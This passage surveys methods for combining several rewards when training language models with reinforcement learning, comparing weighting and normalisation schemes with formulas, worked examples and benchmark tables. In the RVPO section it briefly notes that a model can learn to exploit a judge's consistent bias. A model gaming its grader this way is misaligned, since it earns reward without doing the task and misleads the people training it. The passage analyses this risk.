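Choosing a threshold is easy when an answer is either right or wrong, but a program can pass some tests and fail others. In Liu and colleagues' programming experiments, a program that passed nine out of ten tests received no reward for being short. A lower threshold would reward brevity in programs that don't fully work.

Li and colleagues tested several thresholds in chat training, where a learned model gives each answer a continuous score. All of them led to lower task reward than ordinary GRPO, and the answers became shorter than those of the untrained model. Their alternative, GR³, multiplies the task reward by a factor that depends on length:

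$$\hat r_i = r_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the answer and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its length.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 60.1% of AIME 2024 problems with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after GRPO without a length term. In chat training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than with GRPO and wrote answers about half as long. The method still requires tuning $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat. With continuous scores, it also no longer guarantees that the better answer gets the higher reward, because a slightly worse answer may be much shorter.

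### Groups in which most answers are correct

Conditioning removes the pressure to be brief on problems the model always fails. When every answer in a group is correct, the conditional reward is identical to the ordinary length reward, so the pressure remains at full strength.

The pressure can penalise correct answers before that point. With totals of 0, 1 and 2, the average total in a group is $p(1+q)$. A long correct answer totals 1, so it gets a negative advantage once $p > 1/(1+q)$. If half the correct answers are short, this happens when more than two thirds of the group is correct. Separate normalisation with equal weights has the same threshold. Under joint normalisation, lowering the weight on the conditional reward to 0.25 raises the threshold in this example from 67% to 89%.

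In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) proves the equivalent result for his own length reward and says he believes the effect harmed a training run of a 10-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 43.9% at step 40 to 34.3% at step 78, as the typical answer shrank from 1,122 to 676 tokens. His fix is to set any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. He used it in later runs but never repeated this one, so the diagnosis is plausible but untested.

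A developer who rewards brevity wants the model to prefer shorter solutions, so discouraging a long correct answer is not always a mistake. It does harm when the model also gives short answers to problems that need more reasoning. An earlier stage of Vollmer's project suggests this can happen. Three quarters of its training prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need only short answers, and none were about science. By step 198, the model's answers to the GPQA science questions were about five times shorter, and its score had fallen from 52% to 43%.

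Even a conditional reward can shorten answers too much. When Li and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's method, which penalises length only in correct answers, accuracy on AIME barely changed. But on the easier MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 87.2% for GRPO without a penalty, 76.0% with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one. They attribute the drop to measuring length in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy problems the answers are all about equally long, so a few extra tokens can bring a large penalty. GDPO can amplify small differences in the same way when it normalises a reward that barely varies.

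### When correctness should not always come first

A conditional reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, regardless of length, so a developer can't use a weight to express a willingness to give up one percentage point of accuracy to halve the cost of running the model. The reward also treats all wrong answers alike, so it doesn't train a model to stop early on problems it can't solve. This may be why so many AIME answers exceeded the limit. A developer who prefers short wrong answers to long ones needs at least a small unconditional reward for brevity.

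With three or more objectives, the developer also has to decide which rewards depend on which others. Each added condition makes the final reward rarer. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, half of the correct answers are clear, and half of those are also short. If the brevity reward requires both correctness and clarity, only 2.5% of answers earn it, and about two thirds of groups of 16 would contain no answer that does.

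## Changing the weights as objectives are learned

A conditional reward fixes the order of priorities before training starts. Other methods keep the rewards as they are and change the weights during training. They estimate from each batch which objectives the model can still improve on, and give those objectives more weight in the update.

The argument for changing the weights during training is that a model learns some objectives faster than others. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a model to judge answers by simulating a panel discussion. The format reward saturated after about 50 steps, while the model kept learning correctness, discussion quality and efficiency throughout training. *APEX* (2026) makes the same argument for image generation, where some objectives plateau early and benefit less from further emphasis. If each reward is normalised separately and the weights are fixed, a saturated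 reward still gets its full share of the advantage in every group where it varies even slightly.

### Three rules based on reward statistics

SAW, or stage-aware dynamic weighting, is the method of He and colleagues. It divides the standard deviation of each reward by its mean, both taken over all the rollouts in the batch, and makes the weights proportional to the result:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}$$

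This ratio is the coefficient of variation, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a binary reward with success rate $p$, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3 at a success rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. SAW can apply its weights to the raw rewards before joint normalisation or to the standardised scores in separate normalisation. A developer who has also declared weights multiplies them by SAW's weights.

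The ratio changes if a developer adds a constant to every reward, even though this makes no answer better or worse. With a 50% success rate, a reward of 0 or 1 has a ratio of 1, but a reward of 1 or 2 has a ratio of 0.33. SAW therefore subtracts the lowest possible reward first when a reward can be zero or negative. Subtracting the minimum is harder with a learned reward model, whose scores may have no known minimum.

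*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* introduces SA-MRPO, which uses the distance between an objective's average reward and its maximum. It first computes how saturated the objective is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then reduces the declared weight accordingly:

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average over the whole batch, and the developer chooses the exponent $\gamma$. The method multiplies the standardised scores by the new weights, then applies the batch step of GDPO. With $\gamma = 0$ the method is GDPO, and a larger $\gamma$ moves weight away from saturated objectives more sharply.

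Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use only the standard deviation of each reward, and compute it separately in every group:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j}$$

They reason that a reward that varies more carries a stronger learning signal, and that the small variations in a nearly constant reward are mostly noise.

### One case, three different answers

Suppose a model earns an easy reward 95% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, and the developer has declared equal weights. The first column of results below gives the share of the weight each rule assigns to the hard reward. The second gives this share for the earlier example, in which the model is still learning the easy reward.

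| Rule | Easy 95%, hard 5% | Easy 50%, hard 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| DVAO | 50% | 22% |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 68% | 54% |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 90% | 62% |
| SAW | 95% | 87.5% |

The two rewards in the first case have the same standard deviation, 0.22, so DVAO treats them alike. SAW and SA-MRPO distinguish them because both also use the average reward. But both methods treat a low average as a sign that there is a lot to learn, which is wrong if the objective is impossible to meet.

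In the second case, when the easy objective dominates most, DVAO gives the hard reward less weight than fixed equal weights would.

The differences are larger than they appear from the weights in the table, because the variance of the advantage depends on the squares of the weights. In a group where both rewards vary independently, the hard reward contributes almost 99% of the variance at a weight of 90%, and 7% at a weight of 22%.

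No weight helps with the hard objective in groups where every rollout fails it. At a 5% success rate, this happens in 44% of groups of 16 and 81% of groups of four. A weighting rule can still limit the effect of the easy reward in those groups, as SA-MRPO does, and as SAW does when it weights standardised scores. If SAW weights the raw rewards instead, joint normalisation cancels the small weight on the easy reward, as it does a fixed weight. DVAO doesn't limit the easy reward either, because it gives a weight of 1 to a reward that is the only one to vary in a group.

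### DVAO keeps the balance of joint normalisation

The 7% is also the hard reward's share under joint normalisation, and the match is exact. When DVAO multiplies a standardised score by $\sigma_k$, it undoes the division by $\sigma_k$ that produced the score:

$$\sum_k \tilde w_k A_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j}$$

The numerator is the same as in joint normalisation, so within a group every reward has the same influence as if the developer had added the rewards up. Jiang and colleagues use this identity to prove that DVAO's advantages are never larger than those of joint normalisation. They also argue that the method keeps a model from pursuing one easy objective at the expense of the others, but the identity means that the method cannot rebalance the rewards within a group.

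In the group of 16 from earlier, DVAO gives an advantage of +0.59 to each of the eight short wrong answers and to the long correct one, and −0.76 to each of the long wrong ones. Each value is 0.67 times the advantage from joint normalisation.

Like CorrGRPO, DVAO only changes how much each group counts relative to the others. Its divisor equals that of joint normalisation when the rewards agree perfectly or only one of them varies. DVAO's divisor is larger when the rewards are unrelated or in conflict, so groups with conflicting rewards count for less.

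Jiang and colleagues trained two base models on mathematics problems, with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives average percentages over five benchmarks:

| Training | 4B model: accuracy | 4B model: within limit | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| Correctness reward only | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
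| Joint normalisation | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Separate, without the batch step | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

DVAO was one to three points more accurate than joint normalisation and stayed within the limit more often. On tool calling, it was about five points more accurate at both model sizes. As with CorrGRPO, the weight between groups seems to matter, though Jiang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs.

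Strangely, GDPO left both models far less accurate than before training, although the same method without the batch step worked about as well as joint normalisation. The batch step multiplies all the advantages in a batch by one number, which grows as more groups become uniform. For a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that this number is the square root of the ratio of all groups to those that still vary, or about 3.2 if a tenth of them do. Such large updates might have destabilised training. But Liu and colleagues found that the batch step made training more stable, and no other comparison of GDPO on mathematics shows such a collapse, so these results are weak evidence against separate normalisation.

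### Noise from an objective the model has learned

He and colleagues use two examples with four rollouts to explain why a nearly saturated reward can be harmful. In the example described earlier, separate normalisation enlarged tiny variations in a nearly constant reward until they outweighed a real success on another reward. The other shows that joint normalisation has a similar weakness when the model is only beginning to learn the second objective.

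| Rollout | Deviation of the learned reward from its mean | New reward | Joint normalisation | With SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 | +0.03 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Only the first rollout made any progress on the new objective. Its score of 0.04 is 0.03 above the group's mean, but it happened to score 0.03 below the mean on the learned objective, so the two deviations cancel. The second rollout gets the highest advantage only by chance.

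If these four rollouts were the whole batch, SAW's ratio would be about 0.02 for the learned reward and 1.73 for the new one. The new reward would get 99% of the weight, and the first rollout would have the highest advantage. SAW would also correct the order in the other example. DVAO would leave the first rollout's advantage at exactly zero, because DVAO's numerator is the same sum.

The correction is right only if the small deviations are noise. A reward that averages 0.97 may also have a few low scores that reflect real mistakes, and SAW shrinks those just as much.

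### Weights from gradients

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two methods, only one of which changes the balance between objectives. That one computes a separate gradient for each objective. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, the method updates the weights by

$$I_i = g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

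where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ controls how slowly the weights move. The influence $I_i$ consists of the squared length of the objective's own gradient plus its dot products with the other gradients. An objective gains weight relative to the others if its gradient is long and points in a direction that also improves them.

An objective can have a long gradient even when little is left to learn. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the gradient of a success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average gradients of successes and failures. If two unrelated objectives had success rates of 95% and 5% and equally large differences, their gradients would be equally long, and the rule would leave their weights equal, as DVAO does.

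The dot products also favour objectives whose gradients point the same way. Suppose brevity and clarity each have a gradient of 1 in some direction and correctness has a gradient of −0.5. The sum is 1.5, so brevity and clarity each have an influence of +1.5 and correctness has an influence of −0.75. Correctness would lose weight even though the other two objectives are harming it.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with accuracy, conciseness and clarity rewards on MATH-500. Accuracy and clarity pushed the model in similar directions, and conciseness was largely unrelated to both. The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of that weight went to accuracy. The table compares the results with those from three sets of fixed weights, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run. These are the checkpoints that no other checkpoint matched or beat on every objective.

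| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

The gradient-based run produced the shortest answers even though it ended with the lowest weight on conciseness. The fixed weights had almost no effect on length, so the shorter answers are hard to attribute to the change in weights. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm without group normalisation, changing the weights gave an accuracy of 80.2%, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed weights. The method helped little on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, for which shorter answers consistently reduced accuracy. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a conflict may come from pretraining or too little capacity, and that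 this kind of training can't easily resolve it.

Their other method leaves the declared weights alone. After each step, it tests the model on validation problems and calculates how far the new checkpoint extends the hypervolume, which is the volume of all score combinations that at least one checkpoint so far has matched or beaten. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

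Suppose the only earlier checkpoint scored 0.6 on one objective and 0.8 on another, which covers an area of 0.48. A new checkpoint that scores 0.7 on both adds 0.07 to that area, so the factor is about 0.6. If the new checkpoint adds no area, the factor is 0.5.

With REINFORCE, the factor works like a learning rate that rises after a discovery. In standard GRPO, a factor common to all rewards cancels in the division by the group's standard deviation, so it shouldn't change the advantages. The accuracy of the GRPO runs differed from that of the fixed-weight runs by +1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 points for the three sets of weights, probably by chance.

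### Tool calling, where correctness levelled off first

When He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment with joint normalisation, the model learned to give correct answers before it learned the format, the reverse of what one might expect and of what happened in *JudgePanel*. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then and levelled off much later.

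The much wider range of the correctness reward probably contributed to the delay. Lowering the weight on format because it looked easy would have made the delay worse. Developers therefore have to measure during training which objective is easy, and SAW does this automatically. With SAW, the format reward rose sharply once correctness had levelled off, and plateaued earlier than it did with equal weights.

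The effect on the final models was small. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark, including runs with the gradient-based weights of Lu and colleagues:

| Normalisation | Weights | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Equal | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| Joint | Gradient-based | 33.41% | 35.60% |
| Joint | SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| Separate | Equal | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| Separate | Gradient-based | 33.93% | 36.43% |
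| Separate | SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW scored 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points higher than equal weights in all four comparisons. Differences this small could come from variation between training runs, as with the comparison of GDPO and GRPO. In the summarisation task, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with joint normalisation and from 18.80 to 19.07 with separate normalisation. The same Gemini model graded the summaries in training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to how that model grades.

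SAW's clearest advantage over the gradient-based method is its speed. A training step of the 3-billion-parameter model took 119 seconds with joint normalisation and equal weights, 122 seconds with SAW and 344 seconds with gradient-based weights, which need an extra pass through the model for each objective.

### Seven methods on one model

The best evidence that changing weights can help comes from *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, which compares seven methods on DeepSeek-R1-7B. They include GD²PO, which discards conflicting parts of the advantage, and an adapted version of Focal Reward, a method for grading by many criteria. The model trained on mathematics problems, with rollouts in groups of four. One reward was for correctness and the other was for length, with full marks for answers up to 1,024 tokens and nothing for 2,048 or more. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks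 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, followed by the standard deviation between training runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 8.3% | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 15.0% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 11.1% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 22.2% | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 25.6% | 574 |
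| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 28.3% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was 7.3 points more accurate than GDPO, far more than the variation between runs would explain. Its 2.5-point lead over SAW is uncertain because it rests on two runs of SA-MRPO and three of SAW. On problems like those used in training, with three runs of each method, the model solved 53.3% with SA-MRPO and 51.0% with SAW, a difference larger than the variation between runs.

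The low GRPO score can't be compared fairly with the rest, since those runs also had a format reward and a KL penalty. DVAO scored lower than GDPO here, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. They warn that DVAO's estimates may be unreliable in groups of four or fewer, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

SA-MRPO slightly exceeded the untrained model's average accuracy with answers less than half as long. Accuracy rose on easier problems, from 60.0% to 77.0% on MATH-500. But changing the weights didn't prevent a loss on the hardest problems, which need long reasoning. Accuracy on AIME fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

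The comparison includes GDPO only with equal weights, so it lacks an important control, GDPO with a smaller fixed weight on length. Near the end of training, SA-MRPO had an average length reward of about 0.92 and solved about 53% of problems. With an exponent of 0.75, this gives length a weight of 0.15 and correctness a weight of 0.57. A developer could get roughly the same balance by fixing the length weight at a quarter of the correctness weight. The comparison therefore shows that less weight on length helped, but not that the weight had to change during training.

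In other comparisons with GDPO, which used single runs, SA-MRPO's gains were smaller. Across three mathematics configurations and five benchmarks, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 cases, but more of its answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of the 15. In programming, its programs passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and fewer on the fourth. A larger share of its programs had errors on three of the four.

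### When a learned objective slips back

The increases in overlong answers and broken programs follow from the method. Reducing the weight on a learned objective weakens whatever was keeping the model there. For a small step, the change in objective $a$ is proportional to

$$\tilde w_a\lVert g_a\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq a}\tilde w_k\,g_a\cdot g_k$$

The first term always helps the objective, and the others harm it if their gradients conflict with its own. Suppose two objectives have gradients of length 1 with a dot product of −0.3. With equal weights of 0.5, the first objective improves in proportion to 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If its weight is 0.1 and the other's is 0.9, the result is 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, so it gets worse. With an exponent of 0.75, SA-MRPO reaches the point where the first objective stops improving when that objective has about a fifth as much room for improvement as the other.

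The weight rises again as performance drops, so the decline should eventually stop. The model then settles somewhere below the maximum, and the exponent influences where. On problems like those in training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached these averages:

| Method | Share correct | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 44.8% | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 47.6% | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.5% | 0.966 |
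| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 53.3% | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 54.0% | 0.899 |

This trade-off is reasonable for length but would be dangerous for a safety rule. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct and 99% follow the rule, and that in a group of 16, the only answer that breaks the rule is a correct one. With GDPO and equal weights, that answer gets +1.00 for correctness and −3.87 for the violation, so training discourages it. SA-MRPO with an exponent of 0.75 multiplies the first number by 0.59 and the second by 0.03, which leaves an advantage of +0.47. Correct answers that break the rule would keep a positive advantage until compliance fell to about 80%.

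COVER, Lu and Jiang's method, has the opposite problem. It kept raising the weight on harmlessness after the model had mastered it. It is safer to adjust only the weights on minor objectives. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest further edits to an image, uses five rewards but adjusts only the weights for length and diversity. It compares the measured length and diversity with set targets and smooths the measurements over several batches.

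### Impossible and wrongly scored objectives

SA-MRPO keeps the full declared weight on an objective that the model never meets, because its score is as far as possible from the maximum. This does no harm as long as every rollout fails, because the standardised scores are then all zero. SAW gives such an objective no weight, because the standard deviation of its scores is zero.

A single success can give a hard reward almost all the weight under SAW. Suppose a batch has 512 groups of four rollouts, one rollout earns the hard reward, and half of all rollouts earn an easy one. If $\delta$ is negligible, SAW's ratio for the hard reward jumps from 0 to 45, and that reward gets 98% of the weight. With separate normalisation, the group containing the success would then supply about 82% of the batch's variance, compared with 0.2% under equal weights. If the success was a scoring error, the model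 would learn mostly from that error. He et al. didn't test a reward this rare. Smoothing the statistics over several batches would reduce the jump, but SAW computes its weights from scratch at every step.

An objective's maximum can also be unreachable. In several of the SA-MRPO experiments, the length reward was 1 for an empty answer and fell to 0 at 4,000 tokens along a quadratic curve. An answer of 2,000 tokens earned 0.75. If a problem can't be solved in fewer than 2,000 tokens, a correct answer can't earn the remaining 0.25, but SA-MRPO with an exponent of 0.75 would still give length about 35% of its declared weight.

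*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* also tests what happens when the length score is wrong. A fixed rule set the length reward to zero for about 10% or 30% of answers, regardless of their actual length. This makes a learned objective look unfinished and also increases its variance. Without the errors, training had raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 9.9 to 11.7 points, depending on the method. The table gives the change that the errors caused:

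| Method | 10% of length scores wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | −0.2 points | −5.9 points |
| DVAO | −0.2 points | −10.2 points |
| SAW | −0.4 points | −2.3 points |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.25$ | −0.1 points | −2.7 points |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | +0.1 points | −2.1 points |

All the methods coped with 10%. At 30%, DVAO lost nearly all of the gain from training, and SAW and SA-MRPO lost about a fifth to a quarter of it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. DVAO's larger loss may come from groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong and only the faulty length score varies. In those groups, DVAO gives the length score all the weight, while GDPO keeps its weight at half.

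An objective that the model is slowly learning can have the same average reward and spread as one that it will never meet. Tracking progress over time could help tell them apart. *MRACL*, by Liu, Huo and colleagues, uses progress to choose training prompts rather than weights. It prioritizes prompts whose rewards have recently risen, on the grounds that a prompt with stagnant rewards is either already mastered or too difficult. A weighting rule could similarly track whole objectives, and stop adding weight to one whose average reward stays low for hundreds of steps. But rewards for a hard objective can also stay flat for a long time before the model's first successes, so the rule might stop adding weight too early.

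## Protecting the weakest objective, or training objectives apart

Methods that normalise rewards separately or adapt their weights still add the rewards together, so a high score on one objective can make up for a failure on another. Montero and colleagues call this constraint neglect. For example, a very thorough answer can earn a positive advantage even though it breaks a safety rule. Their method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), replaces the average of the scores with a soft minimum, which gives low scores more influence.

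### A soft minimum instead of an average

RVPO first standardises each reward within the group, as GDPO does. If a rollout has the standardised scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$, its advantage before the batch step is

$$A = -\frac{1}{c}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-c z_j}\right)$$

The developer chooses the risk coefficient $c$. As $c$ approaches zero, $A$ approaches the mean of the scores, which is GDPO with equal weights. As $c$ grows, $A$ approaches the lowest score.

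Suppose one rollout scores +0.5 on both of two objectives and another scores +2 and −1. Both have a mean of 0.5, so GDPO treats them alike, but RVPO doesn't:

| Scores | Mean | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +2 and −1 | +0.5 | −0.02 | −0.36 | −0.65 | −1 |

When a rollout's scores across objectives are close together, the formula is roughly their mean minus $c/2$ times their variance. The approximation fails when the scores are far apart. The uneven rollout has a variance of 2.25, so at $c = 2$ the approximation gives −1.75, but the soft minimum can't fall below the lowest score.

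### Low scores on easy objectives

RVPO singles out the lowest score of each rollout, which may not belong to the hardest objective. For a binary reward with success rate $p$, a rollout that misses the reward has a standardised score of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This is −0.26 if one rollout in 16 earns the reward and −3.87 if 15 of the 16 do. Failing an easy objective therefore gives a rollout a much lower score than failing a hard one.

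In the group of 16 from earlier, this works against the only correct answer:

| Kind of answer | Number | Brevity score | Correctness score | Mean | Soft minimum, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 8 | +1.00 | −0.26 | +0.37 | +0.18 |
| Long, correct | 1 | −1.00 | +3.87 | +1.44 | −0.31 |
| Long, wrong | 7 | −1.00 | −0.26 | −0.63 | −0.70 |

GDPO gives the correct answer by far the highest advantage. RVPO ranks it below the short wrong answers, because being too long lowers an answer's advantage more than being wrong does.

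Measurements by Montero and colleagues are consistent with this. In their medical experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, RVPO gave the criterion with the weakest scores 1.01 times an equal share of influence, while a strict minimum gave it only 0.92 times an equal share.

### Medical answers with up to 17 rewards

The main test of RVPO is the medical experiment described earlier, again with five training runs for each model size. The risk coefficient rose from 0.5 to 2.0 during training. The table gives average HealthBench scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. In the single-grade runs, the judge gave each answer one overall score.

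| Model size | GDPO | Single grade | Strict minimum | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.214 / 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.242 / 0.143 | 0.243 / 0.157 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

RVPO's clearest advantage over GDPO is that it lost much less of its score late in training. The methods differ less at their best checkpoints, where RVPO led GDPO by 0.047 at 14 billion parameters but by only 0.002 at 3 billion. At 7 billion, joint normalisation reached 0.213, almost the same as RVPO.

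The comparison is also biased towards RVPO in two ways. First, Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for $c$ by its HealthBench score on the 7-billion-parameter model, although they then used it unchanged for the other sizes. The schedule matters, since a single run that started $c$ at 1.0 instead of 0.5 finished with a score of zero. Second, the GDPO runs had lost their declared weights, as noted earlier. In single runs, GDPO with working weights finished at 0.213 and RVPO at 0.204, so restoring the weights may help as much as the soft minimum. Adding working weights to RVPO made it worse.

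It is unclear why RVPO holds up better. As the formula suggests, it may stop the model from failing criteria that the model usually meets. But in single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, RVPO improved completeness, one of GDPO's weakest areas, and somewhat reduced communication quality, one of GDPO's strongest.

On tool calling, models trained with RVPO learned the required format faster than those trained with GDPO, which levelled off before reaching full compliance. RVPO's accuracy matched GDPO's with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and was 0.3 percentage points lower with the 3-billion-parameter one.

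Optimizing the minimum can also give an unreliable score more influence. Montero and colleagues randomly flipped the judge's verdicts on the weakest medical criterion. At a 50% flip rate the verdicts were random, yet the criterion's influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times under the strict minimum. HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008, so the noise did no measurable harm. The test covered only random errors on one criterion. A judge that consistently rewards an irrelevant feature could do more damage, because the model can learn to exploit that bias.

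### Discarding rollouts whose rewards disagree

GD²PO removes such rollouts from the update instead of scoring them differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, argue that opposing scores cancel when GDPO adds them up, which leaves a weak and ambiguous signal. (This is a different team from the one that developed GDPO.) They propose two filters. The strict one drops every rollout that has a positive standardised score on one reward and a negative score on another. The other computes how much of the signal survives the addition,

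$$\frac{\left|\sum_j w_j z_j\right|}{\sum_j \left|w_j z_j\right|}$$

and drops the rollout if this share is no higher than a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8. For scores of +2 and −1 with equal weights, the share is 1/3. GD²PO also multiplies what remains of each group by the fraction of rollouts it kept, so prompts with a lot of disagreement count for less.

With two binary rewards that both vary in a group, the strict filter keeps only the answers that earn both or neither. In the group of 16, it drops the eight short wrong answers, which is useful, but it also drops the only correct one, so the update uses only the seven long wrong answers. The other filter doesn't separate the correct answer from the short wrong ones either, because the surviving share is 0.59 for both. A threshold of 0.8 drops all nine, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps them all.

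Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, with one reward for correctness and one for longer reasoning. On API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark, the strict filter was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than GDPO on three models, but the standard deviation over five runs ranged from 1.6 to 6.4 points. With a third reward for format, the strict filter was slightly less accurate than GDPO on the smallest model, while the share-based filter was 0.5 to 2.1 points more accurate than GDPO on all three models.

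A further experiment suggests that training on the discarded rollouts does little harm. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 61.8% accuracy when trained only on the half of the rollouts with the least disagreement, 60.7% when trained only on the half with the most, and 61.6% when trained on all of them. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* compared seven methods in a setting where correctness competed with brevity, and GD²PO was about three points less accurate than GDPO. Discarding correct answers because they are long could explain the difference.

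### One policy for each reward

Another approach is to keep the rewards apart during training and combine the resulting policies. PRISM, introduced in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), has one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. The policies share one language model and differ in their prefix, a learned input that PRISM adds after the prompt.

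To write a token, PRISM runs the model once with each prefix and combines the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k\,\ell_k^{+} - \gamma\,\ell^{-}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The developer sets the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ and can change them after training.

The objectives conflict again at this step. Suppose the correctness policy scores one token 2 logits above another, the format policy scores it 1 logit below, and the remaining policies score the two equally. With weights of 0.55 on correctness and 0.25 on format, the first token's combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.85 logits higher, which gives it a 70% chance of being chosen over the second. If the developer swaps the two weights, the chance falls to 49%. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for two cinema tickets. With the highest weight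 on correctness, the model calls the tool that buys tickets, but with the highest weight on format, it produces a well-formed call to a tool that looks up show times.

Liang and colleagues derive PRISM's combined policy as the one that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a shared penalty for failures and a KL penalty. In theory, then, mixing policies postpones the choice of weights but doesn't remove the trade-off. Training isn't fully separate either, because every positive policy updates the shared model's parameters.

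PRISM's largest gains were in format. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B followed the required format in 81% of its answers after training with PRISM, compared with at most 28% after joint or separate normalisation. Its accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and at most 30.8% with the other two methods. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM's lead in the overall score was only 0.6 points. The published lead for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is eight points, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match its components, and recalculating that average reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

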